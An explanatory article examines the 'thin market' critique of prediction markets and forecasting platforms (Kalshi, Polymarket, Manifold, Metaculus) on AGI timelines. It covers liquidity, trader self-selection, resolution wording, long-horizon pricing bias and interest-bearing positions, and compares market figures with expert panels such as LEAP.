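# The thin-market critique of prediction markets on AGI timelines and doom

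## How the platforms arrive at a probability of AGI, and what critics object to

Prediction markets are exchanges where people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Several of them take bets on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Forecasting platforms publish similar numbers without trading. The four most relevant sites are Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money; Manifold, where they bet play money; and Metaculus, where they state probabilities and earn a score for accuracy. Some questions on these sites concern p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

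Critics say these numbers deserve little trust. They usually call the problem a "thin market", meaning a market with so few traders or so little money on offer that a small trade moves the price. The term covers several objections, some of which could be right even if others are wrong, and each applies more strongly to some of the four sites than to others.

### What a price means

A Yes share pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, and a No share does the reverse. Suppose Yes on "AGI by 2030" costs 30 cents and No costs about 70. Someone who puts the probability at 45% expects a Yes share to pay 45 cents on average, a 50% gain on its price. Someone who puts it at 20% would rather buy No, which they value at 80 cents. Only someone who puts the probability at almost exactly 30% has no reason to trade.

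Buying also moves the price. The optimist takes the cheapest offers first, then the next cheapest, and stops at 45 cents, where buying more has no expected gain. Scott Alexander bases his general case for prediction markets on this effect in his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that if a market did consistently worse than a well-known forecaster such as Nate Silver, anyone could make money by copying Silver's numbers, and their purchases would move the price to match his. Alexander once deliberately pushed a price the wrong way on Manifold, in a market on whether the site's founder would face a felony charge. He spent 200 units of play money to raise the probability from 5% to 95%, and other traders returned it to 5% within an hour.

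The argument holds only if correcting a mistake is worth somebody's while. Astral Codex Ten's guide gives the example of Futuur, a small cryptocurrency site where traders put a 25% chance on humans reaching Mars by 2024. The market held only about $100. Fixing the price would have earned Alexander about $33 after a year's wait, and neither he nor anyone else bothered. The guide says the condition is also likely to fail for a question about AGI in 2050, because the money would earn more in the stock market. A critic of AGI markets can therefore accept the theory but deny that its condition holds.

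### How each site makes its number

Kalshi and Polymarket run order books, which are lists of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. A trade happens when a buy offer matches a sell offer. Kalshi says in a filing with the US derivatives regulator that, at settlement, one side receives a fixed amount per contract and the other receives nothing.

The percentage a site displays may not be a price at which anyone can trade. In November 2026, on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, Yes on the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Because one Yes and one No together pay $1, buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. Buyers were therefore bidding 62.7 cents for Yes while sellers wanted 68.3 cents, and Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%. The 5.6-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, and anyone whose own estimate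 falls inside it cannot expect to profit from buying either side.

Manifold uses a currency called mana. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, users can buy mana or earn it on the site, and can give it to charity, but cannot cash it out. Traders deal mostly with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so they don't have to wait for a counterparty. In the simplest version, the program holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

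If a pool holds 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, the price is 50%. When a trader spends 50 mana on Yes, the program turns the mana into 50 shares of each kind, which brings the pool to 150 and 150. It then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of the two counts is back at 10,000. The trader gets 83.3 Yes shares, 66.7 stay in the pool, and the price rises to 69%. If the pool had held 1,000 of each, the same 50 mana would have moved the price only to 52%. The larger pool has more liquidity, which means people can buy or sell more without moving the price much.

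Metaculus forecasters don't trade. They receive scores, and the scoring rule gives them the best expected score when they report what they believe. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome (Metaculus uses a rescaled relative of this). A forecaster who believes an event has a 45% chance and reports 45% expects a score of −0.69. Reporting 30% lowers the expected score to −0.74, and any other departure from 45% lowers it too. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines the results into a "community prediction" that gives some forecasts more weight than others. In a market, a confident person can stake more and move the price further, but on Metaculus one well-informed forecaster among nearly two thousand barely shifts the median, however sure that person is.

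### What each question asks

The main Kalshi and Polymarket contracts are bets on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. The full rule for Kalshi's contract, as relisted by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, is that it pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, with the "outcome verified from OpenAI". Polymarket's contract for 2025, preserved in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, had nearly the same wording, with "a consensus of credible reporting" as a second source.

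OpenAI therefore decides the outcome. It could announce AGI early as marketing, or delay the announcement even after its systems can do everything a person can. If a rival develops AGI first and OpenAI stays silent, the contract settles No even though AGI exists. Two Manifold markets made one such rival, Google DeepMind, the favourite to develop AGI first, according to The Information, a technology news site.

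The rule also affects who may trade. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* bar employees of the organisation that supplies the outcome, anyone with material non-public information, and anyone able to influence the result. For this contract, they exclude the OpenAI staff who would know most about a coming announcement. There are good reasons for the ban, but it means the price can only move towards what informed outsiders believe.

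Metaculus instead requires a single unified system to pass every test on a list. The first, reproduced in Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on a large exam of academic subjects with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. An AI that could do every office job but could not assemble the model car would not count.

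Manifold hosts many AGI questions with different rules. The best known, *AGI When?*, depends on an AI passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test. One trader objected that no developer will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so a system far beyond human ability could still fail it. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* both require a system able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. In November 2025 a moderator tied the 2028 question to another market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which uses the standard of "drop-in remote workers", AI that an employer could use like a newly hired remote employee. Under that market's rules, passing a long adversarial Turing test does not necessarily count.

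| Site | What must happen | Figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | about April 2026 |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces that it has created AGI | 11–15% for 2026 (a range that also covers Kalshi) | end of 2025 |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | An AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test | "Expected" year 2046 | about May 2026 |
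| Manifold, *Before 2029?* | An AI can do any intellectual task a person can | 29% | about April 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system passes the full list of tests | Median 8 November 2030, middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 | July 2026 |

Kalshi's traders put 26% on an announcement, in a press release from one company, before 2028. Metaculus forecasters put 25% on a qualifying system, including a robot that builds model cars, by late March 2028. These are different events, so the similar figures are no evidence that either number is right. Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general" AI, with an easier list of tests and a median of September 2027, three years earlier than the median for the first question.

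Manifold's 2046 is easy to mistake for a median. A trader on *AGI When?* once noticed that the page showed 2031 although the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 already added up to 62%. Another trader explained that the page shows a weighted average of the years, not the median, and that a long tail of late dates pulls the average upwards. (The last option, 2049, also stands for every later year.) News reports can miss this difference. The Information described Manifold's traders as giving even odds of AGI before or after 2036, but an earlier copy of *AGI When?* showed 2036 as its average.

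Even allowing for that, the two Manifold figures in the table cannot both be right if they describe the same event. If AGI has a 29% chance of arriving before 2029, the average year can be no later than 2043, and it is that late only if all of the 29% falls in 2028 and the other 71% in 2049. Either traders expect the Turing test to be passed much later than the other standard is met, or at least one of the two prices is wrong. The prices alone are not enough to tell which.

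### The critique, and two kinds of error

Put as an argument, the critique has four premises:

1. Few people trade these contracts, so one person can move the price and nobody earns much by correcting it.
2. The forecasters choose themselves, and people who choose to forecast AI may differ from other well-informed people.
3. The contracts pay out years from now, and the money could earn interest elsewhere in the meantime.
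4. Nobody can collect on human extinction, so a bet on it is worthless even to a person who is sure of it.

Critics conclude that the published numbers do not show what well-informed people believe, and that nobody should treat them as evidence about when AGI will arrive or whether it will kill everyone. The fourth premise can also apply to ordinary AGI questions. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* wrote that if such a system exists "we're all done for anyways, so no point having mana".

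Critics who make the thin-market argument often conflate noise with bias. If a forecast is noisy, a published 30% might as easily have been 20% or 40%, depending on who logged in that week. If it is biased, it is wrong in a direction that one could name beforehand. Averaging reduces noise but does not remove a shared bias. If four independent forecasts each scatter by 10 points around the best available estimate, their average scatters by only 5, but if all four run 10 points low, so does their average. A reader who knows the direction of a bias can still use the forecast as a floor or a ceiling, which is not possible when the error is noise.

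Thin trading mostly makes prices noisy. Self-selection among traders biases prices, and prices on extinction are also biased downward because no one could collect the payout. When payouts are distant, traders have less incentive to correct either kind of error, so both can persist.

The sites' track records do not separate the two very well. Manifold advertises forecasts that are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that average doesn't show whether the forecasts run too high or too low, and it covers only questions that have settled. A single settled contract shows even less. Polymarket's AGI contract for 2025 stood at 27% early that year, and Struct's record of the last trades has Yes at a tenth of a cent. That outcome doesn't show that 27% was too high, because events with a 27% chance fail to happen 73% of the time.

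Changes in the median over time are somewhat more informative. If forecasters knew that next year's median would be earlier, they should move it today, so a steady drift in one direction suggests bias. The Metaculus median stood at April 2030 in early 2025. Copies stored by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI, show April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. By July it was November 2030. In about eighteen months, the median had moved three years later and then more than two years earlier. Some of this movement must be a response to real news, but it looks more like noise or overreaction than a steady drift.

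Better evidence of bias comes from outside the markets. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Apart from the company leaders, then, the groups erred in the same direction. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasters suggests, because they were all surprised by the same eighteen months, and it concerns the pace of progress rather than the date of AGI. Still, the people closest to the technology were the most accurate in this period, which is evidence against the most common suspicion about self-selection, that AI enthusiasts make the predicted dates too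 early.

A bias that traders know about can persist if bets are capped and too few people bother to correct it. Scott Alexander gives an example on Astral Codex Ten from PredictIt, an American election market. Many people there bet on Hillary Clinton in 2016, lost heavily and left, and the site has leaned slightly conservative since. Alexander bets against the lean every election year and makes a few hundred dollars. Removing it would take about $85,000, but PredictIt's deal with its regulator capped each bettor at $850. Correcting the lean would therefore take a hundred people who know about it and care about winning a few hundred dollars, and apparently there are not that many.

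## Few traders and self-selected forecasters

### How little money there is

By June 2026, 504 people had traded Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of the year. Struct put their total trading at $78,000, an average of about $155 each, and the money behind open offers at $9,139. Polymarket had earned $71 in fees from the contract, so it had little commercial reason to attract more traders.

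Elections draw far more money than the AGI contract. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, analysed Kalshi and Polymarket for the magazine Asterisk (2026) and found $400 million of bets on Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on Romania's annulled presidential election. The Romanian total is about four thousand times the AGI contract's. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts all of Kalshi's trading in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion.

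Most betting on AI is on questions that settle soon. Schwarz counted $25 million on a few dozen markets about which company will have the best model on a given date, and The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on a single OpenAI release.

Election markets are an extreme comparison, though. Schwarz also identified markets that might give the public useful information, on subjects such as wars, tariffs and recessions. Their median volume was about $42,000, and the AGI contract is ordinary by that standard. Critics are right that it is thin, but so are most of the serious questions on these exchanges.

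Struct's list of recent trades shows only 11 in six days, for 329 shares in all. Each trade involved one of the same two accounts. One always sold Yes at 13 cents, and the other always sold No at 88 cents, which amounts to buying Yes at 12. The market's probability of 12–13% was in effect the gap between these two accounts' standing offers, and it held because nobody wanted to bet enough to exhaust either offer.

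Correcting a mistake in this market would not have paid much. A trader who had studied OpenAI closely and put the chance of an announcement at 5% could have spent $4,500, about half of all the money on offer, on No at 88 cents. That would have bought some 5,100 shares with an expected gain of about $360. The real gain would have been smaller, because the trader's own buying would have raised the price.

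### Two deadlines in the wrong order

In April 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether any company would announce AGI before 2029. Buyers bid 56 cents for Yes and sellers asked 65. Another contract covered the same announcement before 2030, and there buyers bid 54 cents and sellers asked 62. The midpoints implied probabilities of 60.5% for the earlier deadline and 58% for the later one. These can't both be right, because any announcement that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

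The obvious way to exploit this is to buy Yes on the later deadline and No on the earlier one. Yes costs 62 cents. No costs 44, given the 56-cent bid for Yes. The pair therefore costs 106 cents, and this is what it pays:

| First announcement of AGI | Yes on "before 2030" | No on "before 2029" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| During 2029 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Later or never | 0 | 100 | 100 |

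The trade loses 6 cents unless the first announcement comes during 2029. It is worth making only for someone who thinks the chance of that is above 6%, and fees and the long wait raise the required probability further. The trade offers no riskless profit, so the midpoints can stay uncorrected.

Only the midpoints contradict each other; the offers were consistent. A trader who believed 58% for the earlier deadline and 60% for the later one would have had no reason to trade, because both numbers were inside the spreads. Spreads of eight or nine cents are wide enough that the midpoints can put two deadlines in the wrong order, so a difference of a few points between one Kalshi date and the next means little.

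### Whose beliefs a price averages

Even in a market with narrow spreads, the price need not be close to the traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski argued in 2006. Suppose that traders care only about expected profit, that each has the same amount to bet, and that each bets all of it. At a price of 30 cents, $30 buys 100 Yes shares and $70 buys 100 No shares, so the market balances when 30% of the traders buy Yes. The price depends on how many traders are on each side, not on how strongly they hold their views. The Yes buyers could put the chance anywhere from just above 30% to 100%, and the No buyers anywhere from zero to just below 30%, so the average belief could be anywhere between 9% and 51%.

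The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied the same year that people do not usually bet everything they have. They considered traders with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Such traders bet in proportion to their wealth, and bet more when the price is further from their own estimate. The price then equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

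Suppose one trader has $900 and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and another has $100 and thinks it has an 80% chance. The price is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%. At that price the second trader wants 281 Yes shares, which cost $73, and the first wants the same number of No shares, which cost $208.

This reply answers Manski's objection only if people bet as the model assumes. Somebody who puts $20 on AGI for fun is risking little of their wealth, and may behave more like Manski's traders. In the model, the price also depends heavily on who trades, and a well-informed person who never opens an account has no weight. Those two people's beliefs average 50%, but the market gives 26% because one of them has nine times as much money as the other.

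Weighting people by wealth could work well if good forecasters end up wealthier. Manifold comes closest to this because its traders earn mana by being right, although they can also buy it. On Polymarket, a trader's money may come from anywhere, so wealth is weak evidence that the trader knows when OpenAI will make an announcement.

### Who forecasts AGI

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says Metaculus forecasters seem to be "unusually into AI". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says participants in forecasting platforms and prediction markets may lean towards technologists of a particular kind. It adds that people with a stake in AI companies may want to move the published number, which is cheapest to do in a thin market.

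The closest thing to a fair test is to ask different groups the same question. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the Metaculus definition of AGI and gave a median 25% chance of it arriving by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and more interest in AI, used the same definition and gave about 28% by 2030. Interest in AI seems to go with earlier dates, but some of the gap is due to when the forecasts were made, since ChatGPT came out between them and Samotsvety had given considerably later dates in 2022.

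Metaculus's history also counts against the simple explanation that its forecasters are enthusiasts who want AGI to come soon or can't help expecting it. Sarma and colleagues put the site's median at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, and the 2020 figure shows little sign of such a bias.

The best recent comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its organisers recruit the experts instead of waiting for volunteers, though those who accept may still differ from those who decline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. That wave defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional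 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Metaculus definition | 2022 | 2048 | |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 |
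| LEAP superforecasters, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | | 2047 |

The LEAP dates in the table assume that AGI arrives before 2100, but the median expert gave that only an 80% chance, so LEAP's overall forecast is later than the table suggests. Multiplying the table's probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is approximate because medians from different questions do not strictly multiply. Metaculus forecasters put 75% on a date before the end of 2036.

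Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to turn AGI into a list of checkable tests, and that a narrower target is easier to hit, which makes the platforms' dates earlier. Definitions explain less of the gap between LEAP and Manifold. Manifold's question on AGI before 2029 requires a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, which on paper is about as demanding as LEAP's standard. Its traders gave this a 29% chance, more than LEAP's experts gave to AGI a decade later. Manifold's traders therefore seem to expect AGI much sooner than a recruited panel does.

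LEAP's wording may account for some of the rest. LEAP asks when more than half of its panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, so a forecaster has to allow for the time it takes to convince the doubters. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint about another LEAP question, which asked what share of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. The post objects that LEAP treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, because a forecaster might think rapid progress is 60% likely but expect 90% of the panel to notice it if it happens.

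### Whether a small crowd is good enough

Defenders of thin markets say that a price needs only a few knowledgeable traders. Trading may also be rare because few people disagree with the price. Traders can change their offers when news arrives without any shares changing hands, so low volume does not mean the price is out of date. Polymarket's AGI contract gives this defense some support. Its best offers to buy and sell were one cent apart. The gap was 5.6 cents for the leading range in Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's stock-market value, even though traders had put about four times as much money into that contract as a whole.

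Metaculus has a stronger defence because it doesn't need liquidity. Its study of its own questions found that most of the gain in accuracy comes from roughly the first ten forecasters, because averaging even ten forecasts removes most of the individual error. For example, if each forecaster has an individual error of about 20 points and a shared error of about 10, a single forecaster is typically off by about 22 points, an average of ten by about 12, and an average of two thousand by about 10. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, so the finding answers the complaint that there are too few forecasters but not the complaint that they are self-selected.

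Schwarz's study directly tested whether markets with more trading on the real-money exchanges were more accurate. It began with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and narrowed them down to 6,797 on potentially useful subjects, of which 5,703 had settled. Schwarz compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. Higher volume was associated with greater accuracy among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, but made no statistically significant difference among shorter ones.

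This counts against the AGI contracts, which run for a year or more and so belong to the group where higher volume went with greater accuracy. It doesn't prove that more money would make them accurate, since popular questions may also be easier. Schwarz tried to limit that problem by comparing similar markets on the same exchange over time. The result for short markets also gives the defenders less support than it seems to. Schwarz suggests this result may be because some high-volume markets consist of a few people betting thousands of dollars each, or because the busiest markets attract less informed traders.

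Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, which averaged about $8,000 each, are an example of how small markets can go wrong. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one put the chance of a rise in German cases at 3%, and cases then rose. A 3% event will sometimes happen, but Schwarz counts several big misses in this group.

In an interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz guessed that Metaculus is more accurate than real-money markets, though slower to react. Schwarz admitted that the data cannot prove this, because the sites ask different questions.

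### How forecasts about AI have scored

Good calibration on elections and interest rates is weak evidence of good calibration on AI. Schwarz told Collier that AI questions are among the hardest and even the best forecasters do little better than chance on them.

Six months before settlement, Metaculus's community prediction, the source of the AGI dates that journalists quote, had an average Brier score of 0.24 on 21 AI questions. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Across all subjects, the community prediction scored 0.13 at the same distance. Metaculus also computed a second forecast from the same forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records, and it scored 0.12 on the AI questions, half the community prediction's score. Twenty-one questions is a small sample, but it also suggests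 that giving more weight to forecasters with better records can improve accuracy more than adding forecasters.

LEAP gives a better idea of which way forecasts were wrong, which these scores do not show, because some of its forecasts can already be checked against results. Its eighth wave asked about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

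Todd found larger errors. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI systems reached 94% by September.

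Forecasters were furthest off on original mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, while a quarter gave 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. One event cannot refute a 60% forecast, but hardly any of these forecasters can have expected a solution within a year.

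On the questions that have resolved so far, the recruited panels mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Their later dates for AGI are therefore poor evidence that self-selection has made Manifold's and Metaculus's dates too early.

Most of the misses, however, were about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. LEAP defines AGI by performance in every office occupation, which is closer to these slow economic changes than to the advances that surprised forecasters. LEAP's experts may therefore have badly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and still be more accurate than Manifold about when it will be able to do every office job.

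## Payouts that are years away

An economist who trusts LEAP's late dates could bet against Kalshi's 44% on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 by buying No shares. The money would be tied up until the end of 2029 unless OpenAI announced AGI or the economist sold the shares first. Bonds and stocks pay a return during those years. Critics say this is why well-informed people leave wrong prices alone, and thousands of traders would have the same reason to do so.

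### How wrong a price can stay

Suppose a contract settles in four years. A trader is confident that the event has a 4% chance, and bonds pay 4% a year, so a dollar in bonds grows to 1.04⁴, or about $1.17. A No share pays $1 with a probability of 96%, so the trader expects 96 cents from it. To match the bonds, the share must cost no more than 0.96/1.17, or 82.1 cents, which means Yes must cost at least 17.9 cents. If Yes costs 15 cents, the trader expects to earn more from bonds than from buying No, even though the price of Yes is nearly four times what the trader thinks it should be.

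This trader expects a Yes share to be worth 4 cents in four years, so buying one beats holding bonds only if the price is below 4/1.17, or 3.4 cents. The trader therefore has no reason to bet at any price between 3.4 and 17.9 cents. The price can rise almost 14 cents above the trader's 4-cent estimate before such a trader bets against it, but can fall only about 0.6 cents below that estimate before such a trader buys.

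The range grows with the wait:

| Time to settlement | Trader buys Yes below | Trader buys No above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 7.7 cents |
| 2 years | 3.7 cents | 11.2 cents |
| 4 years | 3.4 cents | 17.9 cents |
| 10 years | 2.7 cents | 35.1 cents |

For an event that the trader thinks is 96% likely, the four-year range is the mirror image, from 82.1 to 96.6 cents. For an event at 50%, the range is symmetric, from about 43 to 57 cents. The range is lopsided only when the trader thinks the event is very likely or very unlikely.

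These figures are limits on how wrong a price can stay. The price won't necessarily be wrong, because one that starts at 4 cents can also stay there.

A trader can sell early. Someone who buys No at 85 cents and sells it at 92 six months later makes 8%. But other people have to push the Yes price down first, and they have the same reason to stay out. The upper limit also falls as the deadline approaches, from 17.9 cents with four years left to 7.7 with one. If the price followed the limit down, No holders would earn exactly 4% a year, and the implied probability would fall by more than half in three years without any trader changing their mind.

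The wait for a payout explains very little about contracts close to settlement. In June 2026, Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement by the end of the year had about six months to run and stood at 12–13%. A trader who put the probability at 5% would have preferred buying No to holding bonds whenever Yes traded above about 7 cents. If well-informed people thought the price was too high, the wait didn't stop them from correcting it. A better explanation is that only a few thousand dollars was on offer.

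### Why the error runs towards 50%

The economist Werner Antweiler worked out the general case in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012). The return that traders give up keeps some of them out, which reduces liquidity. It also shifts the price, because the two sides put different sums at risk. Suppose an event has a 20% chance. If Yes costs 18 cents, a buyer expects to gain 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If Yes costs 22 cents, a trader correcting the mistake has to buy No at 78 and expects to gain 2 cents on 78, or less than 3%. When settlement is a year away and bonds pay 4%, traders correct the first mistake and leave the second. Above 50 cents, No is the cheaper side, so the errors that remain are prices that are too low, and these are again too close to 50%.

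Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reach the same result by assuming instead that traders value a later payoff less, perhaps because they would like to bet the money again soon. As in Manski's model, each trader bets a whole budget or nothing. If traders discount a payoff four years away at the same 4% a year and Yes costs 20 cents, anyone who puts the probability between 6.4% and 23.4% bets nothing.

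That removes a much wider band of sceptics than of optimists, but the difference in width alone doesn't move the price. A dollar buys five Yes shares at 20 cents but only 1.25 No shares at 80 cents, so each optimist who leaves takes away four times as many shares as each sceptic, and the two effects cancel if beliefs are spread evenly. The price rises when more traders hold beliefs just below 20% than just above it. Page and Clemen show that a wide range of single-peaked distributions meet this condition when the price is below 50 cents.

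Paying traders the bond rate should remove most of the problem if they are comparing the contract with bonds, but not if they want more than that rate to wait for a payout.

### What past prices show

Page and Clemen tested their model on Intrade, a real-money exchange, using more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The gaps were larger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when settlement was more than 100 days away, but trading volume had no significant effect on it.

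A patient trader would have profited from exploiting the bias. Page and Clemen applied a simple rule to the later half of the markets, buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below. The average return was 9.55%, but a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing. This fits their explanation, though they admit that their model fails at extreme prices. The model implies that nobody should buy at 97 cents with a year to wait, yet people did. Page and Clemen suggest that these buyers enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the published number.

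Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, uses far more data, with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le converts prices and outcomes into log-odds and fits a line between them. A slope of 1 means prices spread from 50% by the right amount. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, so likely events are underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced. On Kalshi, the slope averaged over subjects and trade sizes rises from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 when settlement is more than a month away.

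At a slope of 1.32, with no other bias, events priced at 20 cents happen about 14% of the time. The same correction would lower Kalshi's forecast of an OpenAI announcement before 2028 from 26% to 20%, but its forecast for 2030 only from 44% to 42%. Because the correction is small near 50%, the objection matters much less for a 44% forecast than for a 4% one.

Applying the mean slope to AGI is a guess, however, because AI is not one of Le's six subjects. More than a month out, the slopes for those subjects range from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.73 for politics and 1.74 for sports. Depending on which subject AGI most resembles, 26% could correspond to a probability anywhere from 14% to 27%.

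The horizons studied are also much too short. Le's longest category is "more than a month", while Kalshi's 2030 contract had 44 months to run in April 2026. The longest of Page and Clemen's markets lasted 649 days. Their results can't safely be extended to longer waits, because stretching their fitted curve to two years gives biases of over 30 points for very likely and very unlikely events, which the economist Caleb Maresca calls implausible.

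Forgone interest can't explain everything in Le's data either. Political markets had a slope of 1.34 even in the last hour, when the interest on a stake is close to nothing. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, who also studied Kalshi, found that modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities are together enough to reproduce the bias. The rise with distance fits the opportunity-cost argument, but people may also disagree more about distant events, and Le's descriptive results can't separate the two causes.

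### Paying people to wait

The obvious remedy is to pay traders a return while they hold their shares. Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio suited to each trader's appetite for risk. The exchanges have taken the simpler route of paying interest. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, at 4.05%, on open positions as well as cash. The rate varies, and Kalshi's help page lists it as 3.5%, available only to users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250.

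If the price stays put for four years and Kalshi keeps paying 3.5% interest, a trader who believes the probability is 4% will buy No once Yes costs more than about 6 cents, compared with 17.9 cents if the contract paid no interest. On a four-year contract at 44 cents, people with estimates between 34% and 51% would stay out without interest, but only those between about 43% and 45% stay out with it. Kalshi's AGI contracts had bid-ask spreads of eight or nine cents in April 2026, so for a trader who would otherwise hold bonds, the spread is now a bigger obstacle than the wait.

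Interest helps less if the trader would otherwise hold stocks. If stocks return 10% a year, earning interest lowers the 4% trader's limit only from 34 cents to 27. Kalshi also calculates interest on a position's current value. A trader who buys No at 50 cents and sees it fall to 25 then earns interest on only half the original stake, so a sceptic who bets before a wave of excitement about AI collects less while waiting for it to pass.

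Polymarket introduced a 4% "holding reward" in September 2025 to "keep long-term pricing accurate". It pays the reward out of its own treasury and may change the rate or limit the total. In March 2026, 13 events were eligible, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027, but none was about AI. A trader in Polymarket's AGI contract, which lasted only a year, therefore still gave up the full return the money could have earned elsewhere.

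Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but this did not remove the bias. Page and Clemen plausibly explain that bank interest doesn't make up for the trades a skilled trader would miss. Someone who makes 2% per trade earns a little over 10% from five trades in a row. The people best able to correct the price of a distant contract may also have the most profitable short-term bets.

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) used a simulation to test the effect of paying interest on positions, because too few long contracts have settled since the exchanges began paying it. Each of the 400 simulated markets had ten traders, all played by the language model GPT-5.2 and each starting with $10,000. The true probability was either 5% or 95%, and each trader saw the results of 200 random draws from it. They traded for ten rounds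 and could put the rest of their money into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Maresca varied whether the contract settled in four days or two years, and whether positions earned 4% interest.

| Settlement | Interest | Average error of the last price | Share of wealth in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
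| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

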